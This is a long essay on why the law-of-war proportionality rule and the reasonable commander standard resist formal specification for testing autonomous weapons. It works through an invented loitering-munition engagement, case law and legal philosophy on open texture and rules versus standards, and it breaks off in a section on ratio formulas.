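# Why proportionality and the reasonable commander standard resist formal specification

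## The proportionality rule, the reasonable commander and what a specification must contain

Proportionality is a rule of the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law), which limits how the parties to a war may fight. The rule forbids an attack on a lawful target when the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that the attacker expects are excessive in relation to the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Lawyers test the decision by asking whether a reasonable, well-informed commander in the same circumstances could have judged the attack proportionate.

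States drafted the proportionality rule with human decision-makers in mind. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The engineers who test one want a formal specification, which is a condition with defined inputs that a computer can evaluate as met or violated. "Do not fly outside this area" is easy to convert into such a condition. Proportionality is hard to convert, partly because of the rule's terms and because it compares lives with military gains. It also depends on the judgment of a reasonable commander, which a programmer cannot run as a function.

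### The text of the rule

The main written source of the proportionality rule is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) classes an attack as indiscriminate, and therefore prohibits it, if the incidental civilian deaths, injuries and damage that it "may be expected to cause", alone or together, "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching one that fits this description. Article 57 also requires whoever carries out an attack to cancel it if it becomes apparent that it would break the rule.

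The United States never joined the Protocol, but Schmitt (2013) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that the rule still binds it as customary law. Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, wrote the article to oppose a Human Rights Watch proposal to ban fully autonomous weapons, and he is among the more optimistic lawyers about what such weapons could be programmed to do.

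The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, contains a second, narrower provision. Its article 8(2)(b)(iv) makes some disproportionate attacks a war crime for which a court can convict an individual.

| Element | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | harm that "may be expected" | intentional launch "in the knowledge" that the attack will cause the harm |
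| Degree | "excessive" | "clearly excessive" |
| Advantage | "concrete and direct" | "concrete and direct overall" |
| Harm that counts | civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects | the same, and also widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage |

The drafters of the Statute added "clearly" and "overall" to the Protocol's wording. The book chapter *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity* remarks that "concrete and direct overall" advantage may look like an oxymoron, since the first two adjectives point to the single attack and the third to something larger. For a tester, "clearly" matters more. An attack that is excessive but not clearly excessive breaches the Protocol without being this war crime under the Statute. A test that failed only war crimes would pass all such attacks, so the specification should use the Protocol's wording.

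Henderson and Reece (2018), in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, point out that no treaty defines "may be expected" or "military advantage". The terms have open texture, meaning that no definition settles in advance how they apply to cases nobody foresaw. Wright, who had served as a legal adviser to a US commanding general in Iraq, set out in *'Excessive' ambiguity* to give military lawyers some clarity about the word "excessive" and concluded that there is no bright-line rule.

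### An invented engagement

The following case is invented and describes no real weapon or strike. A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead, which circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. A commander has authorised one to attack mobile rocket launchers. It finds a launcher parked beside an occupied apartment block. From its sensor data, a model on board estimates what an immediate attack would do to the people in and around the building:

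| Civilian deaths | Probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.3 |
| 12 | 5% | 0.6 |

The contributions add up to 0.9 expected deaths. In statistics, "expected" means the average over many repetitions of the same attack. Nobody dies in four out of five repetitions, and two thirds of the average comes from a one-in-twenty chance of twelve deaths. The treaty uses "expected" in its ordinary sense, and nothing in the text settles whether a designer should use the average, the most likely result (zero) or the small chance of twelve deaths.

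The case also contains two decisions, and a tester has to know which one they are testing. The first is the commander's decision to authorise the munition, made before anyone knew about this apartment block. Schmitt holds that a person who launches an autonomous weapon into a situation where excessive harm is likely has broken the rule, and that both the weapon's capabilities and the place where it will operate affect that judgment. Sending this munition over a dense city would raise different questions from sending it over farmland. The second decision, whether to dive beside this building, is the one a simulated run can reproduce. A programmer needs a condition for this second decision, even though the legal duty stays with people.

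### Judgment before the event

Lawyers assess an attack by what the attacker could expect when deciding, and a common mistake is to judge it by the number of people killed. In Schmitt's example, an attacker reasonably expects five incidental deaths but causes fifteen. The attacker has not violated the rule if five deaths would not have been excessive relative to the anticipated advantage. By the same reasoning, an attack expected to cause excessive harm is unlawful even if everyone survives.

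The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the United Nations court for crimes committed in the wars that followed that country's break-up, took the same view when it convicted Stanislav Galić, the general who had commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo. According to the court's summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the judges stressed that the treaty's words are "expected" and "anticipated", and noted a declaration by Germany that decisions must not be judged with hindsight. One shelling they examined hit soldiers and civilians in about equal numbers, but they still found it disproportionate because excessive civilian casualties could clearly be expected when the attackers planned it.

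A test therefore cannot judge compliance by the number of deaths, the most convenient label because a simulator can count them after every run. In the invented case, neither twelve deaths nor none would show whether the munition complied with the rule. The test has to examine the estimate as it stood at the moment of decision.

The test must also check the munition's own estimate. The hypothetical person in the Galić judgment makes "reasonable use of the information available", so information that the attacker had and ignored counts. Schmitt explains what this means for autonomous weapons when he discusses the duty to verify targets. He argues that nobody may use such a weapon on its own if an outside source, such as a surveillance drone, would measurably improve identification and is feasible to use. The 80, 15 and 5 per cent in the table are a fair basis for judgment only if the model behind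 them is sound and nobody ignored better available information about the building. Checking that would require the trace (the record of what a system sensed, estimated and did in one real or simulated run) to include the information available from outside the munition as well.

### Precautions come first

Article 57 requires the attacker to reduce the harm before anyone compares it with the advantage. Schmitt lists the main duties. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that minimise incidental harm, and give warning where circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must pick the one that endangers civilians least. Schmitt rightly faults the Human Rights Watch report for leaving these duties out of its analysis, because the proportionality rule applies to the harm that remains after the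 attacker has taken every feasible precaution.

Suppose the munition could circle for ten more minutes, and the launcher would probably drive off to open ground in that time. If waiting is feasible, an immediate attack is unlawful even if 0.9 expected deaths would not have been excessive. But the launcher might also fire its rockets in those ten minutes, so waiting carries a risk. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports that people often disagree about which precautions are feasible, and that the importance and urgency of the target may affect the answer.

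So deciding whether the duty to take precautions was met already requires a military judgment, before the proportionality judgment begins. Testing for a breach of this duty requires a trace that records the alternatives as well as the actual attack. These include waiting, approaching from a different angle or not attacking, and each needs an estimate of the harm and the military result.

### The reasonable commander

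Article 57 does not contain the phrase "reasonable military commander". The best-known statement of the standard comes from a committee that advised the ICTY prosecutor in 2000 on whether to investigate NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. That campaign involved more than 10,000 strike sorties, and about 500 civilians died. The book chapter *Empathy at War* traces the expression back at least to the 1970s, although some writers credit the committee with inventing the standard.

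The committee began with cases that trouble nobody. An attacker may not bomb a refugee camp because people in it are knitting socks for soldiers, and an ammunition dump does not become immune because a farmer is ploughing nearby. Between these extremes it found four questions unresolved:

- what relative values to give to military advantage and to civilian harm;
- what to include in the totals on each side;
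- over what time and space to measure;
- how much danger a commander must accept for his own forces in order to spare civilians.

Anyone programming the rule would write down nearly the same list. The committee did not answer the questions on it. It expected the answers to vary with the decision-maker's background, and thought that a lawyer who specialises in human rights would probably weigh civilian harm differently from a commander who has seen combat. It added that commanders from different military traditions would not always agree in close cases either. It proposed using the relative values of the "reasonable military commander", which settles whose perspective governs but does not specify the values.

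*Empathy at War* explains why the choice of perspective matters. One can ask whether an act was reasonable without imagining the commander's position, but to ask whether a reasonable commander would have acted that way, one has to imagine being in that position, with the commander's information and under the same pressure.

The committee had to do this for a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge. A NATO crew launched a guided bomb at the bridge, and a passenger train came into view while the bomb was in flight and was hit. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it also hit the train. At least ten people died. An outside analyst argued from the cockpit video that the crew had had more time to react than NATO claimed. The committee replied that even on his figures they had probably had less than seven or eight seconds, in a fast aircraft, with other tasks to perform.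 It saw no basis for investigating the first bomb. Its members had the same footage but disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless with the second, though all of them advised against investigating that one too. The dispute was about recklessness, not proportionality, but it suggests that even a good recording may not settle what a reasonable person would have done.

The ICTY judges in the Galić case worded the test slightly differently, asking whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected excessive civilian casualties. "Person" replaces "commander", which on its face drops the military background that the committee had thought so important. To convict, the judges also required proof that the accused had launched the attack wilfully and knowing the circumstances that gave rise to the expectation.

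Henderson and Reece defend the reasonable commander standard. They stress that the phrase "reasonable commander" refers to the measure for judging a decision, not to the person who bears the duty. The duty falls on anyone who plans, decides on or executes an attack, whatever their rank. They describe the measure as objective but qualified. It is objective because an attacker's sincere belief that the harm was acceptable is not enough; a hypothetical reasonable commander could have reached the same conclusion. It is qualified because this commander has military training and experience, and knows only what was reasonably available at the time.

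The standard therefore requires a decision within a reasonable range. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which Schmitt quotes, allows a "fairly broad margin of judgment". Two competent officers with the same information could decide differently about the apartment block. One attacks because the launcher is about to fire on a town. The other holds back because of the one-in-twenty chance that twelve people will die. If both views are reasonable, both officers have acted lawfully.

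Before a computer can evaluate "could have", someone must decide whether an attack passes when at least one reasonable commander would accept it or only when all of them would. On the reading just given, an attack passes if at least one reasonable commander with the available information could judge the harm not excessive. The Galić wording, taken literally, makes an attack disproportionate if a reasonable person *could* have expected excessive casualties, so a single reasonable objector is enough to condemn it. The two conditions agree in clear cases but give opposite verdicts whenever reasonable people differ. The judges probably did not intend this contrast, since they regarded the shelling before them as clearly disproportionate and had no need to choose. The reading that leaves commanders a margin fits the committee's report and the ICRC's commentary better, and it is what "the reasonable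 commander standard" means here.

### What a formal specification must contain

A usable specification needs three parts: inputs that a program can read from a trace, a function that maps those inputs to a verdict of met or violated, and an agreed way to tell whether the verdict is right, which software testers call an oracle.

A simple safety requirement has all of them. An example is that the munition must never strike within 200 metres of a marked hospital. The inputs are the positions of the strike and the hospital, and the function subtracts 200 from the distance between them in metres. Anyone who doubts a verdict can measure the distance again.

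Engineers use such a function to search for failures in simulation, a method known as falsification. A search program sets up a scenario by choosing conditions such as the wind, the hospital's position and the amount of sensor noise. The simulator runs the scenario and produces a trace, which the function scores. If the impact fell 240 metres from the hospital, the score is 40, and the search then changes the scenario to try to lower it. The next run might score 15, and a later one −3, which is a failure because a negative score means a violation. The search is looking for a scenario *s* that makes the score, *ρ*(*s*), as small as possible.

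Without *ρ*, the simulator can still generate any number of attacks beside apartment blocks, but none counts as a failure or as closer to failure than another, so the search has no target. Officers may be able to judge a few dozen traces one by one, but a search can need many thousands, and it needs each verdict before it can choose the next scenario.

The inputs are the most promising part of the proportionality rule to specify. The munition's trace can hold the launcher's position, the distance to the building, the choice of warhead and the three probabilities. Schmitt sees no obstacle in principle to programming an estimate of civilian harm, but he thinks machines are unlikely to assess military advantage robustly in the near future, because it depends on the state of the whole battle. The same launcher is worth more as a target when it is about to fire than when it is out of rockets,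 and the munition's sensors may not be able to detect the difference.

The function has to turn these inputs into "excessive" or "not excessive", so it must relate deaths to military gain. These values are often called incommensurable because they have no common unit.

Even a plausible function would lack an oracle to check it against. If one formula permits the attack on the launcher and another refuses it, no measurement can show which is right. Case law is the natural place to look for an authority, but Henderson and Reece find little there. Their most recent example is the Old Bridge of Mostar, which Bosnian Croat forces destroyed in 1993. The ICTY's trial judges accepted that the bridge was essential to the opposing army's supplies but held, over a dissent, that the harm to civilians was disproportionate. Henderson and Reece object that the judges counted effects such as psychological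 distress, which in the two scholars' view fall outside the rule, and barely weighed that harm against the military advantage. The appeal judges decided the matter on a different ground and did not rule on proportionality. A developer who calibrated a function on this case would be relying on a disputed majority verdict that the appeal did not settle.

An oracle exists for some cases. The committee on the NATO bombing thought that in many cases reasonable commanders would agree that the harm was clearly disproportionate, and a function that approved the bombing of the sock-knitters' camp would be indisputably wrong. Such cases can expose a bad function, but they cannot confirm that a function is right in contested cases, which plausibly include the launcher beside the apartment block. For contested cases, a developer can replace the rule with a proxy threshold, such as a maximum of one expected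 civilian death per launcher. The search could then look for attacks that exceed the threshold, and a value of 0.9 would pass. Any failure it found would be a breach of the threshold, and whether the attack also broke the law would still be open to argument.

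## Defining civilian harm, military advantage and the circumstances that matter

The 0.9 expected deaths in the invented engagement include only people the explosion would kill. Under the treaty, injuries and damage also count, alone or in combination. Whoever writes the specification has to decide what goes into the harm figure, and then do the same for military advantage, where the facts are harder to find and lawyers disagree more.

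### What counts as incidental harm

Suppose the engineers extend the onboard model so that it also predicts injuries. If the munition dives from the north, the model predicts 0.9 deaths and 3 injuries. If it dives from the east, the model predicts 0.7 deaths and 9 injuries. A program can pick the less harmful approach only after someone has decided how many injuries weigh as much as a death. Separate limits for deaths and injuries would not avoid this, because the combined harm from an attack just under both limits can still be excessive. So the problem of comparing things that share no unit arises in calculating the harm, before anyone weighs it against military advantage.

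Lawyers also disagree about which kinds of harm count. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports on a 2016 meeting in Quebec, where about twenty military, academic and government experts from sixteen countries discussed the rule's terms. The organisers gave one session to types of harm whose relevance might be controversial: illness and mental harm, economic loss, displacement, and damage to objects that civilians and armed forces both use.

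Much can depend on whether a specification counts mental harm. Henderson and Reece criticised the judges in the Mostar case for counting psychological distress. If a specification counts it, almost every attack beside an occupied building causes some harm, and the model has to predict how badly a blast will frighten people whom the munition's sensors cannot detect. If a specification leaves it out, it counts one resident's broken wrist but not the trauma that stops another from ever working again.

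Even the word "incidental" is in dispute. Sari describes the Lesser Effect Thesis, under which civilian harm is incidental only when it is a side effect of the attack and not its main effect. A programmer who adopted that view would need to add a step that compares the harm to civilians with the attack's other effects before applying the proportionality rule.

### Later effects

Suppose that, in the same engagement, a power cable to a hospital two streets away runs past the launcher. The blast has a 30 per cent chance of cutting the cable, the hospital's generator then has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and five patients would die if it failed. This adds 0.3 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.15 expected deaths and raises the total from 0.9 to 1.05. With a proxy threshold of one expected death per launcher, the attack passes if the modeller counts only deaths from the blast itself, but fails if the modeller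 includes the hospital deaths.

Chatham House's research paper *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (2018) offers a test for which civilian harm counts. An attacker must include harm that would not occur but for the attack and that a reasonable person in the attacker's place should have foreseen. Such harm counts even if it is distant, delayed or several causal steps removed from the attack. The paper gives the example of a strike on a power station that stops water purification, so that civilians fall ill and die.

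The test excludes only harm that another actor causes and that does not arise from the attack's physical effects. For example, the attacker need not count people the enemy executes in retaliation for a strike. But civilians whom the enemy forces to stand beside the target as human shields must be counted, because the attacker's own weapon would kill them. The hospital patients would count too.

Some lawyers think this test is too wide. The experts who drafted a manual on air and missile warfare could not agree on whether, or how far, such later effects count, and some experts would exclude harm that is too "remote". Chatham House replies that nobody has explained what remote means. The treaty's wording supports its position, because the drafters required the advantage to be "direct" but did not require the same of the harm.

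Foreseeability is harder to turn into an input. What an attacker should have foreseen depends on the time and resources available, and on whether the attack was planned or responded to a target that had just appeared. A staff with a week to plan can obtain a map of the electricity grid, but when a munition detects a launcher, there may be only a minute to decide.

So the figure should include the 0.15 if an officer at headquarters has the cable on a map, but not if nobody on the attacker's side could reasonably have known about the cable. The munition's sensors would detect the same street in both cases. A log can record what people knew, but deciding what they should have found out requires another judgment about reasonableness.

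### The average and the worst case

After deciding what counts towards the harm figure, the specifier still has to decide how to summarise the spread of outcomes the model produces. For comparison with the apartment block, a second invented site has the launcher beside a pump house with one attendant. An attack there kills the attendant nine times out of ten and never harms anyone else.

| Way of summarising the outcomes | Apartment block | Pump house |
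|---|---|---|
| Average number of deaths | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Most likely number of deaths | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one death | 20% | 90% |
| Highest number of deaths in the best 95% of outcomes | 2 | 1 |
| Highest number of deaths in the best 99% of outcomes | 12 | 1 |

The apartment block is the safer place to attack if judged by the most likely result, but far more dangerous if judged by the last row. The average is 0.9 for both places, so it does not distinguish a 5 per cent chance of twelve deaths from the near-certain death of one attendant. The 95 per cent figure is unstable. It is 2 for the apartment block only because the chance of twelve deaths is exactly 5 per cent, and it would jump to 12 if that chance were 5.1 per cent.

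Chatham House holds that the word "expected" in the proportionality rule implies no particular degree of certainty, and that the likelihood of a harm affects only the weight it receives. That reading rules out using the most likely result, which would give a one-in-twenty chance of twelve deaths no weight. But it doesn't require the weight to be the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, as the average assumes. A commander could reasonably think that a one-in-twenty risk of killing several families deserves more weight than the 0.6 deaths it adds to the average.

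A specifier could use the worst case instead, but would then have to decide which unlikely outcomes to exclude. If the simulator runs for long enough, it may produce an outcome, with a probability of one in 100,000, in which the blast ignites a gas main and sixty people die. If that outcome counted in full, hardly any attack near a building would pass. Limiting the test to the worst *plausible* outcome means choosing a minimum probability for a plausible outcome, and the treaty doesn't give one. A sensible compromise is to limit both the average and a high percentile, though the specifier then has to justify two limits.

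Published accuracy figures give little information about rare outcomes. The standard measure for bombs is the circular error probable, the radius of a circle that contains half of the impacts. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, Chapa (2022) reports that it fell for American bombs from roughly 1,200 feet in the Second World War to 25 feet for laser-guided weapons in the war in Southeast Asia. But it doesn't measure how far outside the circle the other half land. Two loitering munitions could both have a circular error probable of three metres, yet one might never miss by more than five metres while the other loses its guidance once in twenty dives and hits the fifth floor.

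The probabilities are estimates. If the chance of twelve deaths is really 6 per cent and the chance of none is 79 per cent, the average rises to 1.02 and the attack fails the threshold it previously passed. Even after 475 comparable attacks, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) would be about one percentage point, as large as the difference between 5 and 6 per cent. No armed force is likely to have records of 475 attacks beside similar buildings. A simulator can produce any number of runs, but more runs do not correct its errors. Chapa argues that military institutions have a moral obligation to improve such predictions, since commanders who intend to act proportionately will generally cause less harm with better forecasts.

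Armed forces already make estimates of this kind. Schmitt describes a procedure called collateral damage estimation, which estimates civilian casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the probability that civilians are in nearby structures, and what those structures are made of. The estimate determines how senior an officer must approve the attack. The approving commander still has to decide whether the harm is excessive, after considering the military advantage. Schmitt expects autonomous weapon systems to produce such estimates about as reliably as armed forces do now, because the procedure already relies heavily on algorithms. None of the factors he lists concerns later effects such as the hospital's loss of power.

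### Concrete and direct military advantage

Some lawyers read "military advantage" more broadly than others. The ICRC's 1987 commentary, which Gisel quotes, limits it to gaining ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces. The manual on air and missile warfare includes anything that directly helps one's own operations or hinders the enemy's. A purely political or economic gain does not count. The Quebec experts also generally excluded psychological effects on civilians, such as the hope that power cuts will lower their morale.

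The experts agreed that a "concrete" advantage must be real, definable and quantifiable, and that hope and speculation do not qualify. This definition gives no unit for measuring advantage, so the word "quantifiable" is less helpful to a programmer than it may sound.

Most of the experts also linked concreteness to likelihood. If there is a 50 per cent chance that an enemy commander is inside a building, the advantage of striking it grows, though by less than if his presence were certain. One suggestion was that size can make up for low probability only to a point, so an enormous but extremely unlikely gain does not count. Chatham House finds no such minimum probability for harm. If both positions are right, a formula that multiplies size by probability for both harm and advantage is wrong about advantage, because it gives some weight to very remote gains that should have none.

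The experts disagreed more about what makes an advantage "direct". One proposed counting an advantage only if it follows from the attack in a single causal step. A program with a causal model of the attack could check that. Several others rejected the proposal because they thought it reduced proportionality to an exercise in metrics, whereas commanders look at the entire situation. One said that militaries have no specific test of directness. The experts also disagreed about timing. One required the advantage to appear in the short run, while several thought that destroying a weapon counts even if the enemy would have used it only much later.

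The experts also discussed a hypothetical enemy command post in a crowded city centre, where a direct attack would cause excessive harm. A power station on the outskirts supplies the post, but also homes and hospitals. One expert thought that destroying the station would offer a smaller advantage if the post had generators. Another thought it would then offer no concrete and direct advantage, because the post would go on working. A third saw little advantage even if the post had no generators and considered the attack disproportionate. They all reasoned from the same written facts, so better sensors would not have resolved the disagreement.

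Suppose the town within the rocket launcher's range has interceptors that stop most rockets. The view reported from Quebec was that such defences may reduce the advantage of attacking an enemy missile site but would usually not change whether the attack is lawful. A different answer would penalise a state for protecting its own people, since every shelter or interceptor it built would restrict its freedom to attack.

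The launcher might instead threaten only the town's civilians. Several experts counted protecting civilians as a military advantage and pointed out that it is sometimes the whole purpose of an operation. A few doubted that such a gain is "military". Anyone writing a specification has to choose between these views before giving the launcher a value.

### One strike or the attack as a whole

Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, declared when they ratified the Protocol that military advantage means the advantage of the attack as a whole and not only of isolated parts of it. The usual illustration is the Allied bombing around the Pas de Calais in 1944, which was meant to mislead Germany about where the invasion would land. Each raid offered little advantage on its own, but the deception as a whole was valuable.

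The limits of "the attack as a whole" remain unclear. One author extends it to the entire military campaign. The experts in Quebec held that it must be an operation with defined limits, and some warned that if victory counted as the advantage, it would probably seem to outweigh any harm. In the Galić case, the prosecution asked the judges to assess each shelling and sniping incident separately, and the judges did so for at least one shelling.

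Assessing the whole operation instead of a single strike changes both the advantage and the harm. Suppose the launcher is one of six, each beside a similar apartment block. Destroying one would hardly reduce the rocket fire, but destroying all six would end it, so the advantage of the whole operation is far more than six times that of a single strike. The expected deaths from all six strikes total 5.4. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one strike kills twelve people is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent.

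The experts similarly said that if an operation aims to disable all command posts, the attacker must also consider the cumulative harm to civilians. The trace of a single dive does not contain the total advantage or the total harm, so the test would need the operation's plan and the results of the earlier strikes as inputs.

### The safety of the attacker's own troops

Suppose soldiers could reach the launcher on foot and destroy it with less danger to the residents but more to themselves. The attacker might want to count the soldiers' safety as part of the advantage of using the munition instead.

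The experts generally counted the safety of troops as a military advantage when an attack is meant to defend them. Destroying a tank that is about to fire on one's own soldiers offers more advantage than destroying the same tank when it is not, and could justify more incidental harm. Many of the experts refused to count troop safety in planned operations. The commander could keep the soldiers safe by not attacking, so the attack does not achieve their safety. Counting it would also be open to manipulation, because sending more soldiers into danger would justify harming more civilians.

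A few experts would consider the safety of troops in every attack, though one of them set a limit, using NATO's high-altitude bombing in 1999 as an example. Flying low might cause five civilian deaths and endanger the pilot, while flying high might cause seven and keep the pilot safe. If the target justifies no more than five deaths, the attacker may not add the pilot's safety to the target's value to justify the other two. On this reasoning, the safety of the foot patrol could not justify additional deaths from the munition. Another expert would never count the safety of troops, because soldiers accept risks that the state may not shift onto civilians. Australia and New Zealand, by contrast, declared that military advantage includes the security of attacking forces.

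A specification can represent any one of these positions, for instance by assigning a higher value to a target that is firing on friendly troops. A government must choose one, and two allies using the same munition may choose differently.

### Facts outside the weapon's sensors

Even after a government has settled these legal disputes, the value of a target can still change with the circumstances. In one of Schmitt's examples, an attack on a command post is expected to kill five civilians. The attack yields more advantage early in a war than when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. In another, destroying a tank far from the front yields less advantage than destroying one that is firing effectively on friendly forces.

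The Quebec experts reached a similar conclusion about an enemy commander travelling in a taxi with the driver and four other civilians. The advantage of killing him would depend on his rank, how many other commanders were in the area, how easily the enemy could replace him and the importance of the town where his forces were operating, none of which a camera above the taxi would show.

No function of a munition's sensor data can always judge proportionality correctly, because the right verdict can depend on facts the sensors don't record. Suppose the sensors record an enemy launcher beside an apartment block. Let *x* be that data and *f* the function that turns it into a verdict. On Monday, the launcher is one of the enemy's last, and a friendly convoy is about to come within range. By Thursday, the convoy has taken another road and the enemy's army is collapsing. The launcher and the street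 look the same on both days, so *x* is the same and *f*(*x*) gives the same verdict. If the harm is acceptable on Monday and excessive on Thursday, that verdict is wrong on one of those days.

One remedy is to add an input, *w*, for the state of the war, making the function *f*(*x*, *w*). The munition cannot observe *w*, so headquarters has to supply it and keep it current until the dive. If headquarters sends a list of facts, someone must have decided beforehand which facts matter. If it sends a value already assigned to the launcher, a person has already made the difficult judgment, and the test checks only whether the munition acted on it.

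### Open texture, vagueness and moral disagreement

An argument from the philosophy of language suggests that no list of the facts that could belong in *w* can be complete. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, uses the vocabulary of this argument to describe many targeting provisions as open-textured and highly dependent on context. He contrasts them with the precise parameters that AI requires.

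The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". He was arguing against the view that one can completely translate a statement about the world into statements about what people would observe if it were true. In one of his examples, a substance passes all of chemists' exact tests for gold but also gives off a new kind of radiation. The definition of gold would not settle whether the substance was gold, because nobody who framed the definition had considered such a case.

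H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but its drafters may never have considered a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and that their aims are therefore not fully settled either. If they never weighed the quiet of the park against children's pleasure in toy cars, they formed no preference that a judge could discover and apply. Hart added that rules could settle every case in advance if the world had only a finite number of features and people knew all of them and all their combinations.

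A simulator is a world of that kind, because its designers chose the features and a search program can only recombine them. A specification may therefore produce sensible results in a million simulated runs and fail when the munition encounters something the simulator leaves out. Suppose the launcher's crew has mutinied and is firing on its own army. The launcher works and is within range of the town, so a specification based on those features assigns it a high value, even though destroying it would now help the enemy. The specification has no input for a mutiny, and its writers never decided how much one should matter.

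Waismann distinguished vagueness, which more exact rules can remove, from open texture, which they cannot. "Excessive" is vague because no sharp boundary separates acceptable from excessive harm, and one more slight injury never seems to make the difference. A government could remove this vagueness by declaring that more than one expected death per launcher is excessive, though the number might be a poor choice. Vestner expects the use of AI to make the law of targeting more objective over time. That is plausible for vague terms, as armed forces settle on numbers and definitions, but these would not help with a case nobody had thought of.

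Moral disagreement is a separate problem. Two officers can agree on every fact and on the meaning of "excessive" and still differ in how much weight they give the residents' lives. Neither more information nor a sharper definition would resolve this, so the developer has to choose whose weighting to use.

If officers disagree about a simulated attack, a tester should therefore find out why before changing the specification. The officers may be assuming different facts, drawing a vague line in different places or valuing lives differently. Open texture mainly affects inputs such as "military advantage". The drafters left "excessive" open on purpose, much as legislators do with "reasonable" or "fair".

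### Rules, standards and the growth of exceptions

Legal theorists call a provision of this kind a standard and contrast it with a rule. Louis Kaplow, in "Rules versus Standards" (1992), distinguishes the two by when someone decides what the law requires. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour on an expressway is a rule because the legislature has already decided which speeds are too fast, and the court only has to establish how fast the driver was going. A ban on driving at "excessive" speed is a standard because the court decides afterwards what was excessive. A rule takes more work to write but less to apply, so it is worth writing when similar cases occur often, while a standard takes less work overall when cases are rare and varied.

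By this reasoning, a standard was a sensible choice for proportionality in 1977, since attacks differ in many ways and few reach a court. In simulation, however, a search program may need thousands of verdicts on similar scenes, which makes a rule more attractive. Kaplow also stresses that rules can be complex, so a developer might try to write a very long one.

Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) shows why a formal specification could become unmanageably long. A rule is a generalisation that serves its purpose in most cases but not all. Schauer gives the example of a restaurant that bans dogs to spare its customers annoyance. The ban excludes dogs that would annoy nobody and lets in other nuisances.

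A threshold of one expected death per launcher would produce both kinds of mistake. It would permit an attack with 0.9 expected deaths when the launcher has run out of rockets, and forbid one with 1.05 when the launcher is about to fire on a crowded barracks. The developer could add an exception for launchers that are about to fire, but it would also apply when interceptors are certain to stop the rockets. Excluding those cases would require another exception for interceptors that are running out of ammunition, and none of this would cover the mutineers. Each exception leads to another because it also relies on a generalisation, such as that a launcher about to fire endangers the attacker's side, which is usually but not always true.

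Each yes-or-no circumstance doubles the number of combinations, so ten circumstances produce 1,024 and twenty produce more than a million. The developer cannot assign each circumstance a fixed effect and add the effects together, because the circumstances interact. For example, the stock of interceptors matters only if the launcher can fire. A final clause such as "unless the harm would be excessive in the circumstances" would end the list of exceptions, but it would also bring back the standard. The alternative is to stop adding exceptions and accept some wrong verdicts, which Schauer regards as a drawback of having a rule.

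### Unforeseen cases for people and machines

Schmitt replies to the argument from unforeseen cases by conceding that algorithms would probably not account for every situation that might arise in combat, but he says the same of a person who faces confusing events and has little time. The law requires both to be reasonable but does not require perfection.

He also gives an example of human failure. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for an attacking aircraft. The ship's computers correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. The official investigation discussed "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort information to fit the situation they expect.

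Schmitt's reply is a good answer to the claim that open texture alone makes every autonomous weapon system unlawful, but it is less useful for writing a specification. People sometimes notice when a situation is new, though the Vincennes crew did not. An officer who saw the launcher firing on its own army would probably reconsider the attack without an instruction about mutinies. A fixed function calculates a verdict from its inputs, and nothing in the result shows that an unforeseen fact has made it worthless. Even a machine with better judgment than any officer would leave testers without a written condition for checking its verdicts.

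Another reply is that operators can confine the weapon to situations they have foreseen. Schmitt discusses limits on area and time, and the 2012 US policy he cites requires an autonomous weapon to stop or ask for human input if it cannot finish an engagement in the intended period. Such limits reduce the expected civilian harm, which may be close to zero in an empty stretch of desert with no apartment blocks or hospital cables.

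Limits on where and when a munition may operate are less effective for military advantage, because a mutiny or a ceasefire can happen within the permitted area and period. The munition can check its position and the time, but to check that the situation is still one that was foreseen, it would need a list of everything that could make it unforeseen. A short time limit helps somewhat, since the state of the war is less likely to change in ten minutes than in ten hours.

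## Comparing harm with advantage by formula

Even if headquarters keeps the munition informed about the state of the war, and the government has defined harm and military advantage, the specification still needs a function that compares the two and classifies the harm as "excessive" or "not excessive". Such a function is easy to write, but every candidate either contains a number that the law doesn't supply or allows attacks that nearly everyone would call disproportionate.

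### A fixed ratio

The simplest candidate limits the harm, *H*, to a fixed multiple of the advantage, *A*:

*H* ≤ *k* × *A*

Let *H* be the expected deaths and *A* a score for the target's military value. The constant *k* is the number of expected deaths that one point of advantage can justify. If *k* is 0.5 and the launcher scores 4, the limit is two expected deaths. The attack beside the apartment block passes with 0.9 expected deaths, and it still passes with 1.05 if the modeller includes the hospital patients.

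In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers adopt a formula that divides harm by advantage and treats an attack as legal if the result does not exceed a threshold, *p*, whose value they leave open. On their reading, the proportionality rule sets a ceiling, so several possible attacks can be proportionate.

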